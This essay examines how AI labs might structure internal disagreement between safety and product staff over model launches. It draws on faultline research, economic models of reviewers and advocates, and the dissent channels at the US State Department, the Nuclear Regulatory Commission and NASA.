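In 1998 Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan proposed a way to predict where a group will split into factions, and called the likely dividing lines faultlines. A faultline is strong when people who differ in one respect also differ in others.

Take two invented labs. In each, two people from the safety team and two from the product team meet to decide on a launch.

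| Lab | Member | Training | Closest friends work in | Launch bonus | Estimate of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safety 1 | Research | Safety | No | High |
| A | Safety 2 | Research | Safety | No | High |
| A | Product 1 | Engineering | Product | Yes | Low |
| A | Product 2 | Engineering | Product | Yes | Low |
| B | Safety 1 | Research | Safety | Yes | High |
| B | Safety 2 | Engineering | Product | No | Low |
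| B | Product 1 | Research | Product | Yes | Low |
| B | Product 2 | Engineering | Safety | No | High |

The labs are equally diverse, since each has two researchers and two engineers, two people with a launch bonus and two without, and so on. But in Lab A, a safety person shares none of the four traits with a product person, while in Lab B, any safety person shares exactly two with any product person.

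Lab A will probably split between safety and product over whether to delay a launch for more tests. It will split the same way over bonuses, and over whether to hire researchers or engineers. In Lab B, Safety 1 and Product 2 are the people who worry about catastrophe, but Safety 1 has the same interest as Product 1 on bonuses, and would side with Safety 2 in a dispute over the two teams' budgets. Everyone in Lab B will eventually need support from someone they have just argued against, so they have a good reason to stay polite.

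Suppose the safety pair in Lab A asks for three more weeks of testing. The product pair objects, and the safety pair attributes this to money because the delay would cost both product people their bonus. The product pair thinks the safety pair would object to any model. Both pairs discuss the dispute with friends who already agree with them. By the next launch, everyone in the room can predict the vote before seeing any test results.

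The safety pair may well be right. People who worry about catastrophe tend to choose safety jobs, and once there they see more of the test results. But their warnings have become less useful to the lab's leaders. If the pair objects to every model, it can make the lab stricter, but it can't help leaders tell dangerous models from safe ones. A product team that approves of every model can't help them do that either.

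### What the evidence on faultlines supports

*Demographic Faultlines* (Thatcher and Patel, 2011), a retracted meta-analysis of 39 studies covering 4,366 teams, concluded that strong demographic faultlines, such as those formed by sex, race and age, increased both task and relationship conflict and reduced performance. That conclusion no longer stands because Thatcher and Patel found errors that they believed might affect their conclusions, and decided to retract the paper and redo the calculations (Retraction Watch, *Doing the right thing*).

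Its much larger replacement, *A meta-analytic integration of the faultlines literature* (Thatcher, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), combined 168 studies of 24,953 teams. It distinguishes dormant faultlines, where members' differences coincide, from activated ones, where members experience the group as split. Teams with dormant faultlines had more conflict, but overall they performed no worse and their members were no less satisfied. Dormant faultlines made activated ones more likely, especially when they followed demographic differences, and activated faultlines went with more conflict and worse performance.

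Thatcher and colleagues even found that teams with dormant faultlines discussed their information more thoroughly, after accounting for activation. So Lab A may have an advantage over a lab where all four people think alike, as long as its people don't come to see each other as two camps. Its safety and product people know different things, which they can combine in the meeting.

Most of this research concerns small teams, while a lab has thousands of employees. *Organizational Demographic Faultlines* (2021) describes several first attempts to apply the idea to whole organisations, which assume that such splits develop much as they do in small groups. This is plausible, but people in a large company can also avoid the other side altogether. A product manager in a large lab may receive only the safety reviewer's verdict, without the reasons they would have to hear in a small team.

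### Dissenters need a part in the decision

Even without hostility, a team can waste its dissent if the people who object have no say in decisions. In *Minority Dissent and Team Innovation* (2001), Carsten De Dreu and Michael West studied two sets of teams, one self-managed and the other combining different specialisms. They asked how often a minority openly opposed the majority and how much members took part in the team's decisions. In both sets, teams with more minority dissent introduced more innovations, but only if participation was high.

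The proposed explanation is that dissent makes people think of new possibilities, and participation lets those possibilities affect what the team does. Without participation, the dissenter makes an argument and the team carries on as before. This matters for labs that encourage criticism but let only a few people make decisions, as Anthropic does with its Risk Reports.

De Dreu and West counted innovations, though, whereas a safety review often does its job by recommending that the company wait. Their evidence is also correlational, and a manager open to new ideas might encourage participation, dissent and innovation all at once. It supports the modest claim that listening to objections is different from letting objectors influence the outcome, and that dissent without influence may achieve little.

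### Can a company argue and still decide quickly?

Participation and disagreement both take time. A company can spare the few extra minutes that the students in the pilot experiment needed. The more serious worry is that objections will keep coming and nobody will ever make a decision.

In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989), Kathleen Eisenhardt studied the top management of eight microcomputer firms in the 1980s, when technology and competitors changed so fast that indecision was dangerous for a firm. The teams that made big decisions quickly used more information than the slow teams and compared more alternatives.

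Conflict by itself did not make a team slow. Fast and slow teams differed in how they ended it. Fast teams used a rule that Eisenhardt called consensus with qualification. The executives discussed the question and tried to agree. If they could not, the chief executive and the executive responsible for that area decided, taking the others' views into account. Slow teams tended to wait for agreement until a deadline or outside event forced a decision.

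The rule lets people argue as hard as they like, because everybody knows the argument will end. It may also protect relationships, since nobody has to give in for the company to move on. This fits later work by Eisenhardt and colleagues, which, according to de Wit, found that firms whose top teams had a lot of task conflict without personal hostility did better than firms with either no conflict or a lot of relationship conflict.

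Eight firms are too few to prove that the rule speeds up decisions, and capable executives may decide quickly and handle arguments well whatever their rules. But Eisenhardt found a few firms that had conflict and still decided quickly, in an industry where delay was especially harmful. That is enough to refute the claim that conflict always paralyses a company.

Disagreement within OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group doesn't have to delay a launch, because the group only advises. Deadlock is more likely where two people decide together, as Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer do. The lack of a rule for breaking ties between them could be an advantage in a safety decision, though a microcomputer firm would have seen it as a defect. It would help if a tie means the model stays at its current stage until someone produces better evidence.

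Eisenhardt's rule also assumes that everyone knows which executive is responsible. When the dispute is about releasing a model, the head of product and the head of safety both have a good claim to that responsibility. The lab will get a quick decision from either one, but more disputes will end in a launch if the head of product decides, and in further tests if the head of safety does.

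## How much disagreement should an organisation want, in theory?

A lab can require both its head of product and its head of safety to approve a launch, or let either of them approve it alone. Economists have studied such rules since the 1980s, along with the broader question of how much people in an organisation should differ. Their models leave out most of what goes on between colleagues, but they make it easier to see when the benefits of disagreement outweigh the harms.

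### Two reviewers who judge separately

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares organisations in which two people must both accept a project with organisations in which either can accept it alone. People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. An organisation that requires both to agree will accept fewer bad projects but also reject more good ones.

Suppose two reviewers at a lab make mistakes independently, and each passes a dangerous model with probability 0.3 and blocks a safe one with probability 0.2. If both must approve, a dangerous model gets through only if both make a mistake, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. But a safe model also needs both approvals, which it gets with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the lab blocks it with probability 0.36.

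If either reviewer can approve a model alone, a safe model is held back only when both block it (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). A dangerous model is released unless both block it (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51).

| Rule | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Both must approve | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Either may approve | 0.51 | 0.04 |

The two rules differ only when the reviewers disagree. Out of 100 models, 5 of them dangerous, the reviewers would disagree about roughly 2 dangerous models and 30 safe ones. Blocking all of these is better than approving them all if approving a dangerous model is more than about 14.5 times as bad as blocking a safe one. A single reviewer's expected results are exactly halfway between those of the two rules, so a lab that picks the right rule will gain from adding a second reviewer, unless the gain is too small to justify the extra review.

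The lab's leaders learn very little from a split vote alone. In this example, a model that one reviewer approves and the other blocks has a 6.5% chance of being dangerous, compared with 5% before review. Sah and Stiglitz assume that people can't communicate everything they know, and in most of their analysis reviewers report only a verdict. Reviewers at a lab can give their reasons, and leaders may then learn that one reviewer saw something the other missed. A lab can also choose a restricted release, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking abilities, whereas Sah and Stiglitz allow only acceptance or rejection.

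### When the second reviewer copies the first

The calculation assumes that the reviewers' judgments are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. If the second reviewer always copies the first, the miss rate returns to 0.3 and the false alarm rate to 0.2, whichever rule the lab uses. If the second reviewer copies half the time and judges independently otherwise, requiring both approvals gives a miss rate of 0.195, so half of the improvement is lost.

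Reviewers can make the same mistakes without copying each other. If two reviewers read the same report on an AI model's abilities, and the report is based on a test that was too easy, both will probably underestimate the danger. A lab therefore gains little from adding reviewers who rely on the same tests and share the same assumptions. This is the best argument in the theoretical model for wanting colleagues who disagree, although people can also judge independently and reach the same conclusion.

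A second check may also make the first reviewer less strict. Sah and Stiglitz found that when two reviewers must both accept a project, each should set a lower bar than if either could accept it alone, because the other will also check it. This can be sensible. If each reviewer passed half of the dangerous models and blocked a tenth of the safe ones, together they would have a miss rate of 0.25 and a false alarm rate of 0.19, both slightly better than one stricter reviewer. But if they rely on each other so much that each passes more than about 55% of dangerous models, the lab will miss more of them than it did with one reviewer.

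The model also assumes that when both people must accept a project, one rejection ends it permanently. A lab can change a blocked AI model and resubmit it, which is useful if the changes really improve it. But if the lab resubmits a dangerous AI model unchanged and the reviewers judge it afresh each time, a 9% chance of approval per attempt becomes about a 25% chance of approval within three attempts.

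### Leaders who need their staff's effort

Even staff with no vote on a launch can resist it by working less hard. In *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (2005), Landier, Sraer and Thesmar asked whether a company might benefit from employees willing to do this.

In their model, a leader chooses one of two projects and an implementer carries it out. The leader has private evidence about which project is right, but also has a personal favourite. The implementer has a favourite too, which the leader doesn't know when choosing. A project succeeds only if it is the right one and the implementer works hard on it. Implementers are more willing to work hard on a project if they like it, and if they believe the leader chose it because of the evidence.

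In a hypothetical lab, the leader can launch a model now or rebuild its safeguards first. Before any evidence arrives, the two options are equally likely to be right. The leader's evidence points to the right one 80% of the time, and the leader values a successful launch three times as much as a successful rebuild. The evidence now favours rebuilding, so there is an 80% chance that rebuilding is right and a 20% chance that launching is. For each option, the leader multiplies the chance that it is right, the chance that the staff will work hard on it, and the value of its success.

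| Staff | Value to the leader of launching | Value to the leader of rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| All prefer launching | 0.2 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.30 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.16 |
| Evenly divided | 0.2 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.30 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.40 |

The chances of hard work follow from the assumptions that success is worth 1 to an implementer who likes the project and 0.25 to one who doesn't, and that the burden of working hard is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If all the staff prefer launching, the leader launches despite the evidence, because hardly anyone would work hard on a rebuild. If the staff are divided, the leader can't count on more effort for a launch than for a rebuild, so rebuilding becomes the better choice.

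Following the evidence also makes the leader's orders more believable. Staff in the like-minded lab learn nothing from an order to launch, since the leader would have given it anyway. Staff in the divided lab know that the order reflects the evidence, so even those who dislike it have some reason to work hard. Over many decisions, the divided lab succeeds 40% of the time and the like-minded lab 25%.

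The drawback is weaker motivation. Half the time, people in the divided lab get a project they dislike, and then only 20% of them work hard. If the leader's evidence were right only 60% of the time, the divided lab would succeed at most 22.5% of the time, even if the leader always followed the evidence, while the like-minded lab would still succeed 25% of the time. So dissent is most valuable when the leader has good evidence and might otherwise ignore it. Landier and colleagues also warn that if nearly all staff oppose the leader's favourite project, they can push the leader into choosing the one they prefer, whatever the evidence.

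Like the organisations in this theory, labs depend on skilled people who can withhold their effort. But the leader in the theory has better information than the staff, whereas a lab's safety staff often know more about a model's dangers than its leader does. A product team may also be able to launch without much help from the safety staff who object. And half-hearted work in the theory only makes a project fail, while at a lab it could let a dangerous model go out with poor monitoring. A lab that wants this kind of restraint on its leaders needs reluctant staff to slow the launch down rather than do their part of it badly.

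High pay weakens the restraint that staff disagreement places on decision-makers. Landier and colleagues found that if an implementer earns enough from any successful project, their opinion of it hardly affects their effort. At labs that give staff valuable shares, people who think a launch is a mistake may work on it as hard as everyone else.

### Giving opposite causes to different people

A lab also needs someone to find the evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask when an organisation should give opposite causes to two advocates, as courts do with prosecution and defence, instead of asking one impartial person to investigate both. They assume the organisation can base rewards on the decision it makes, but not on how hard people looked for evidence.

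Suppose a lab launches if it finds evidence only for launching, delays if it finds evidence only for delay, and chooses a limited release if it finds evidence for both or neither. The lab can't reward an impartial analyst for a limited release, because the analyst could earn that reward by doing nothing. So it offers the analyst a bonus if the decision is to launch or to delay.

Suppose each search, whether for evidence in favour of launching or against it, succeeds half the time. An analyst who searches for only one kind earns the bonus half the time. An analyst who searches for both earns it only by finding exactly one kind, which also happens half the time, so the second search doubles the work without raising the expected bonus. An analyst who has already found evidence for launching has even less reason to look for evidence against it, since finding some would cancel the bonus.

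With two advocates, the lab pays one a bonus for a launch and the other a bonus for a delay. An advocate who doesn't search for evidence has no chance of a bonus. If both search, each has a one in four chance. Both therefore have a reason to search, and the lab hears both sides.

Advocates have a reason to hide evidence that hurts their cause, so the lab depends on the other side to find it. Unlike a judge, a chief executive who decides on a launch usually has a stake in the outcome. The two sides may also have unequal access to evidence. If the product team controls the model, the computers and the test results, a safety advocate may be unable to investigate, even with a strong motive to do so.

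A lab's sales and safety staff already act as opposed advocates to some extent, but their rewards aren't symmetrical. Labs rarely pay anyone a bonus because a model wasn't released, and someone paid that way would want to block safe models too.

Dewatripont and Tirole's argument doesn't require advocates to be sincere, so Nemeth and colleagues' doubts about assigned critics don't undermine it. An advocate who finds a serious flaw in a model has helped the lab, even if nobody believes the advocate is sincere.

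An organisation might also pay for evidence directly. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that base pay on the information people provide as well as on the decision. It still finds that people with a stake in one side cost less to hire than impartial people. A lab could therefore pay reviewers for every serious flaw they find, and might do well to choose reviewers who already suspect the model is dangerous.

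### People who disagree look harder and tell less

Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, explain how disagreement can lead people to search for evidence without a bonus for either side. In their model, a leader consults one adviser before choosing a number, such as how many weeks to delay a launch. Both want the delay to fit the real danger, and each suffers a loss equal to the square of the error. They differ only in how long they expect the right delay to be. The adviser can work to find evidence and can hide it from the leader, but can't fake it.

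Suppose the leader expects 2 weeks to be right and the adviser expects 12. Without evidence, the leader will choose 2 weeks, which the adviser thinks is 10 weeks too short. The adviser's loss is the square of that gap, or 100. If the adviser finds evidence and both give it as much weight as their original opinion, the gap halves to 5 weeks and the loss falls to 25. The adviser therefore gains 75 from persuading the leader, in addition to what anyone would gain from knowing more. If they had started 2 weeks apart, this gain would have been only 3, and if they had agreed, it would have been zero.

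However, an adviser who wants a long delay will hide some results that make the model look safe. The adviser will report very reassuring results, because those change the adviser's own mind, but may hide mildly reassuring ones. The leader knows this, so when the adviser reports finding nothing, the leader suspects hidden good news and chooses a shorter delay than before. This gives the adviser another reason to search, because reporting nothing shortens the delay.

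If every adviser worked equally hard, the leader would do best with one who shared the leader's opinion and hid no evidence. But advisers choose how hard to work, and Che and Kartik prove that at least some disagreement is then better than none. A slight difference of opinion makes the adviser work harder and hide almost nothing. They don't prove that more disagreement is always better. If the leader tends to dismiss unwelcome evidence, an adviser with extreme views will expect to be ignored and may not bother to search. Doubts about the adviser's competence have the same effect.

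Disagreement over values helps less. An adviser who thinks the leader cares too little about a disaster can't expect a test result to make the leader care more, so the adviser has less reason to run the test. Che and Kartik found that a small difference in values doesn't reliably help the leader, and in one numerical example it did harm. On this theory, a lab should prefer safety staff who estimate the danger differently from its leaders over staff whose values differ, though in practice people often disagree about both.

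Che and Kartik also conclude that the leader should not hand the decision to the adviser. Advisers who can decide no longer have to persuade anyone, so they put less effort into finding evidence. This seems to count against giving a safety team the final say. But Che and Kartik judge the result by the leader's own beliefs and goals. If leaders underestimate the danger, or bear only a small part of the harm, what is best for them may not be best for everyone else. In Che and Kartik's model, the leader also searches harder for evidence after giving up the decision. If the head of safety decides, the people who want to launch have to find evidence that the AI model is safe, and they usually have more staff and computers for that work.

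The assumption that advisers can hide results but not fake them is reasonable for many technical tests, since colleagues can often rerun a test if they know about it. The assumption that advisers lose nothing by telling the leader is less realistic. At a lab, someone who brings bad news may lose a promotion. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when advisers lose something by disclosing evidence, an adviser who expects others to disclose more may disclose less, and a leader can end up worse off with more advisers. The leader of a lab with twenty worried employees may then hear no more than the leader of a lab with two, if each employee expects someone else to take the risk.

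### Staff who can leave and rivals who can launch first

People who disagree with their employer can look for one they agree with. If many do, each lab will become more like-minded, and labs that want dissent will have to pay for it. Landier and colleagues report in the 2009 version of their paper that dissent can still be the best arrangement when implementers choose their employer.

Che and Kartik argue that a dissenting adviser has a reason to take the job for less pay if they expect the leader to hire someone more agreeable in their place, because refusing would make the decisions worse. The same reasoning could keep a worried safety researcher at a lab, at least until resigning seems more useful than losing another argument. It also means a lab can exploit researchers' concern about safety by paying them less than their work is worth.

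Rival labs present a harder problem. In Sah and Stiglitz's paper, the rule that either reviewer may approve originally described a market, where one firm can take up an idea that another has rejected. Frontier labs are in this position even if each requires two approvals internally. Suppose five labs have each built an equally dangerous model, and each has a 9% chance of approving its model by mistake. If they judge independently, there is a 38% chance that at least one will release its model. If one lab improves its reviews enough to eliminate this mistake, the chance falls only to 31%.

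A rival can also change the rule a lab should use. Suppose a lab thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, so it requires both reviewers to approve. Its leaders then guess that a competitor would cause 80% of the harm anyway, so they count a miss as only 10 times as bad. That is below the threshold of 14.5, so by the same calculation they should let either reviewer approve, even though the model is no safer.

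Even if the guess is right, the calculation favours launching too much. It treats the harm as fixed once somebody releases a dangerous model, although a second release may add to it. It also leaves out that rivals may be making the same guess. Five labs could each release a dangerous model because they expect the other four to do so, even if all five would have preferred to wait.

### Who chooses the dissenter?

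All these theories depend on the dissenter being present when the leader decides. A leader who can replace an unwelcome critic with an agreeable one can remove the restraint before it has any effect.

Landier and colleagues worked out when a leader would want staff who might disagree. If the leader's evidence is very reliable, both the leader and the company's owners want some dissent, because the leader also benefits from giving orders that sceptical staff will believe. If the evidence is very poor, neither wants dissent. In between, the owners want some dissent but the leader prefers staff who fully agree. Evidence about the dangers of a new model probably often falls in this middle range, since tests can reveal a lot without settling how dangerous the model is.

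Their example is Jean-Marie Messier, who ran the French media group Vivendi. In 1999 Messier wrote that a chief executive whom nobody criticises ends up making mistakes, and that he wanted executives with convictions of their own. A few paragraphs later, he wrote that he had hired all but two of Vivendi's top executives himself, after checking that they shared his vision. He fell from power about three years later, when the cost of Vivendi's acquisitions became clear. The case shows that a leader can sincerely want criticism and still hire people who are unlikely to offer it, though one case can't show that more independent executives would have stopped Messier.

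In a related study of listed American companies, Landier and colleagues found that firms performed better when more of their top executives had joined before the current chief executive took over. They acknowledge other explanations, such as that executives may leave companies that are already doing badly.

Landier and colleagues propose that the board help hire key executives, and that a chief executive need its consent to dismiss the chief financial officer. A lab could give its head of safety the same protection. There is some statistical evidence from banks on whether powerful risk officers reduce losses. The rule would also protect a head of safety who was incompetent or objected to everything, so the board would need to be able to tell good objections from bad ones. If the directors hear about each dispute only from the chief executive, they will probably consent to the dismissal.

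## Do official channels for dissent change decisions?

Staff who don't trust their managers to pass on an objection need another way to reach the people in charge. Some organisations provide a dissent channel, an official procedure for sending a disagreement to senior decision makers, with rules for replying to dissenters and protecting them. The US State Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and NASA have each run one for more than twenty years.

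### The State Department's Dissent Channel

In 1970 more than 50 American diplomats signed a letter to the secretary of state opposing the invasion of Cambodia, and someone leaked it. According to Berndt and Holzer in *The State Department Dissent Channel*, President Nixon phoned a senior official in the middle of the night and demanded that the department fire them all. The department did not fire them, and in February 1971 it gave officers the right to submit a dissenting statement. By April 1972 it had created a formal Dissent Channel. The first instructions did not require anyone to act on a message. After a group of younger officers objected, the department made one office responsible for replying.

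The Policy Planning Staff, which works directly for the secretary of state, handles Dissent Channel messages. It has two working days to acknowledge a message and 30 to 60 to send a substantive reply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"*. The sender can't appeal. The rules in the State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) call for "serious, high-level review and response", but nobody has to investigate who is right.

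US diplomats sent an average of almost nine messages a year through the State Department's Dissent Channel between 1972 and 2017, with a record 33 in 1977. *Stifling Dissent* (Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, 2020), a report for the watchdog group POGO, found that many insiders regard the channel as a last resort. Former diplomats told POGO that replies may simply repeat the existing policy. Joseph Cassidy, who wrote a memo challenging the US embassy's political strategy in Iraq about five years after the invasion, doesn't recall any formal reply. Long afterwards, Cassidy heard informally that the memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

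### Four messages and what happened afterwards

During the war in Bosnia, diplomats protested that the United States was doing too little to stop the killing. NATO began a major bombing campaign in August 1995, and a peace agreement followed that autumn. The massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995 is a more obvious cause of the intervention than the protests, though the dissenters sometimes get part of the credit. The government had heard such protests for years without intervening on that scale.

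In 2016, 51 diplomats asked for military strikes against the Syrian government in a memo that leaked. Secretary of State John Kerry met several of them to discuss it, and press reports described him as sympathetic. President Obama did not order the strikes. President Trump struck a Syrian air base the next year, but in response to a chemical attack. The diplomats had at least partly persuaded the head of their own department, but he could not make the decision alone.

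More than 1,000 employees signed a message in early 2017 against Trump's ban on travel from several mainly Muslim countries. This message also leaked, and the White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said the signers "should either get with the program or they can go". The administration replaced the ban in March, but only after federal courts had blocked it. The Supreme Court let a later version stand.

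In July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul used the State Department's Dissent Channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. They urged the department to speed up the evacuation of Afghans who had worked with the United States. The White House announced evacuation flights the next day, though officials had already been planning them. Kabul fell a month later. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, told senators that year that the Dissent Channel had influenced "my thinking" and "my actions". The message may have sped up the evacuation, but the timing can't show by how much. Although the warning was correct and senior officials read it, the evacuation came too late for many people.

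None of the four clearly changed a policy, but even a good channel would fail in most cases like these, because people turn to it after ordinary persuasion has failed, often over a policy the president has chosen personally. Smaller requests may succeed more often. In 2017 a security specialist, Elzar Camper, proposed giving the department's security bureau more say in vetting visa applicants. The department's leaders mostly passed over the proposal's main points, but the bureau's leaders used some of them in meetings with White House staff.

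Berndt and Holzer argue that dissent messages more often adjust a policy, delay it or influence how leaders think about the problem years later. Holzer used to oversee the channel, and so has seen evidence that outsiders have not, but also has a reason to think well of it. The recent messages that would settle the matter are still classified.

### Retaliation at the State Department

Department policy forbids retaliation, but the known cases are discouraging. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach describe how an ambassador to Australia punished Arthur Purcell, a labour officer, for messages criticising the Australian government. In 1978 a board agreed that this was retaliation and removed several poor ratings from Purcell's file, but he had already been pushed into retirement, and the ambassador stayed for three more years. In 1994 two diplomats in Dublin used the channel to oppose a visa for the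 president of Sinn Féin, the political wing of the Provisional IRA. The inspector general found that their ambassador, Jean Kennedy Smith, had retaliated against them. She received a formal reprimand but kept her job. The two diplomats may well have been wrong about the visa, since the visit went ahead and the IRA declared a ceasefire some months later. A channel still has to protect dissenters in their position, because nobody knows in advance who will turn out to be wrong.

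Dissenters can also be punished less openly. The foreign service dismisses officers who go too long without promotion. Promotion depends on assignments, which colleagues hand out partly on reputation, so a manager can damage an officer's career by describing them as difficult.

The State Department's manual still mentions the dissent channel and exempts messages sent through it from the review that staff need before speaking publicly. But The Foreign Service Journal (2026) describes an award for constructive dissent given to officers of USAID for a message whose existence the secretary of state had publicly denied. The Trump administration dismantled USAID, the foreign aid agency, in 2025. If the journal's account is right, the officers could hardly expect a reasoned answer from the secretary.

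### Nuclear regulators who refuse to sign

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, set up its channel for dissent in 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. NRC staff mostly disagree about technical questions, which an investigation might settle.

Since 2006 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had two procedures for dissent. Under one, the non-concurrence process, employees who help write or review a document can decline to approve it and explain why in writing. Their supervisor adds an opinion, and a senior manager decides whether to change the document. The form also records whether the employee was satisfied with the outcome.

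The Differing Professional Opinion process is for challenging a position that the agency has already adopted. Until the NRC changed its rules in 2026, a typical case went as follows:

1. An employee or contractor submitted the objection, after trying to settle it informally or explaining why they hadn't.
2. The agency formed a panel of at least three people, where possible from outside the chain of command of anyone involved. One was supposed to come from a list suggested by the dissenter.
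3. The panel agreed a summary of the issues with the dissenter, read internal documents, interviewed staff and wrote a report.
4. A regional administrator or office director made the decision and explained it in writing.
5. An employee who was still dissatisfied could appeal to the executive director for operations, a senior career official.

The dissenter could also ask the agency to publish the file. This process is a much more serious inquiry than a State Department reply, though it isn't fully independent. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* points out that the dissenter's nominee on the panel is always outnumbered. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000), one former employee complained that a panel member had to check their own calculations.

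### How often the NRC's procedures changed something

Staff filed an average of almost 15 non-concurrences and just over three Differing Professional Opinions a year from 2010 to 2018. Some clearly had an effect. In one case about new reactor fuel, an official rejected an employee's objection and the employee appealed. In 2019 the executive director announced several changes to the agency's procedures and thanked the employee for prompting them.

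There seems to be no reliable figure for the share of dissents raised through official channels that changed a decision. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found that the agency's tracking data confirmed complaints about delay but contained nothing on other complaints, such as poor or biased reviews. The best substitute is the dissenters' own opinions.

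| People asked | Result |
|---|---|
| 27 staff with experience of the process, 2000 | 9 said the agency had directly addressed their issue |
| People who filed non-concurrences, surveyed in 2013 | 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding |
| 9 people who filed Differing Professional Opinions, in the 2014 review | 7 said the process had added value to the final decision |

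The first figure comes from the inspector general, the second from Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) and the third from NRC (2014). The improvement from the first row to the last may be real, since the agency revised the process in 2004. But the 2014 review surveyed only the 12 filers who still worked there, so it missed anyone who had left in disgust. In 2000, one former employee told the inspector general that they had left because they had filed an objection.

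These are also opinions about whether the agency listened, and a dissenter who lost a fair argument may still feel ignored. None of the figures measures whether the dissenters were right, and a channel could change many decisions but make some of them worse.

### What filing does to a career

In the 2013 survey of people who had filed non-concurrences, three quarters believed that they had received a worse performance review because they filed. Government Executive also reports that 63% felt excluded from work activities and 25% said that supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. An earlier audit gives some support to the complaint about reviews. In 2010, the inspector general found that several people had received lower ratings in the period right after they filed, but could not show that the objection was the cause, according to the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act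 (FOIA) Request* (2018).

Van Schooten and Schwellenbach report that every respondent to a 2016 survey about Differing Professional Opinions had suffered some negative consequence, but this figure is misleading. Lochbaum, a fierce critic of the NRC, concedes in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018) that the 100% could represent a single respondent. Lochbaum had heard privately from more than one dissenter who reported harm, so there were probably at least two, which is still too few for a percentage to mean much.

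Other dissenters did well. Six of the nine dissenters in the 2014 review said they had received an award, and seven said their managers had been supportive. The more formal process may offer better protection, or the people who were treated badly may have already left.

Their colleagues' beliefs matter at least as much, because they determine who will object next. In 2015, about a third of all NRC staff thought the two procedures harmed careers, and about half didn't know whether they did. Around 15% would refuse to use them, mostly because they feared the consequences. Yet the share of staff who thought it was safe to speak up had risen from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, with no significant change after 2009. Few private companies, and no frontier lab, publish figures like these over so many years, so the NRC may look worse than other employers partly because it surveys its staff and publishes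 the results.

### Faster answers since 2026

The NRC's channel has often been slow. Most Differing Professional Opinions between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, though the recommended time was 120. The inspector general found one objection that had been open for about nine years, and a director who took seven months to communicate a decision after receiving a panel's advice.

Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) describes the much shorter targets the agency set in March 2026. Non-concurrences, which had been taking 59 business days, should now take 11 to 15. Differing Professional Opinions should take 11 to 21 business days, compared with the old goal of 135. Staff assigned to a case will work on nothing else until they finish it. The agency will also check whether it has dealt with the same issue before, and it will use a screening tool to rank objections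 by safety importance so that serious ones get more resources.

A quick answer helps a dissenter when the decision is about to take effect. Letting people concentrate on one case is an easy way to save time without losing quality. The screening is riskier because engineers often disagree about how dangerous something is. If the agency ranks an objection as unimportant at the start, it may be deciding the dispute before anyone has investigated it. Mike King, the executive director for operations, says the reviews will be as thorough as before, and two trials of the new non-concurrence process averaged 7.5 business days. Those trials show that the process can be fast, but they are little evidence that it catches mistakes.

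The reform also responds more to the complaints of the managers who decide objections than to those of the people who file them. Harrison had found that the managers mostly worry about how long the process takes, while the filers mostly worry about whether it works. Congress asked for an objection's effect on schedules to be in proportion to its importance. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that supports new nuclear technology, had also called for faster reviews and for "off-ramps" that would let the agency end some reviews early.

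### NASA's engineers and their separate chain of command

After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA tried to give objections more weight before they became formal disputes. It divided responsibility between two chains of command. Programme managers oversee the mission, its budget and its schedule. Engineers, safety specialists and doctors with what NASA calls Technical Authority oversee technical standards, and managers need their agreement to depart from those standards. These specialists report to their own superiors and are funded separately from the programme they review, so a manager who dislikes their advice cannot cut their budget or block their promotion.

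If the two sides disagree, each can take the matter up its own chain of command, and NASA's administrator decides if nobody below can settle it. Anthropic's policy leaves this kind of deadlock unresolved.

Any NASA employee can also file a formal dissent. The two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, then each side's position, reasons and recommendation. In an emergency, they can present their cases orally instead. The lowest-ranking manager with authority over the question decides in writing, and the dissenter can appeal repeatedly, up to the administrator. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach report that managers usually put the disputed decision on hold in the meantime. Managers can go ahead only if they accept responsibility for the risk.

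Writing down the agreed facts together is a sensible first step because it helps both sides see whether they disagree about the evidence or about how much risk to accept.

NASA keeps no central record of the procedure, so its effectiveness is hard to judge. By 2020 at least two disputes had reached the administrator. Nigel Packham, a NASA safety manager, helped with two cases that took between four and seven months, but the published accounts don't record whether either case changed a decision. NASA forbids retaliation against dissenters but names no penalty for it.

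In the best-known disagreement at NASA since the Columbia accident, the dissenters lost. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned part of the foam insulation on its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons and decided to launch anyway. The two officials accepted his decision because the astronauts could shelter in the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, but that doesn't prove Griffin was right, because risky launches usually succeed.

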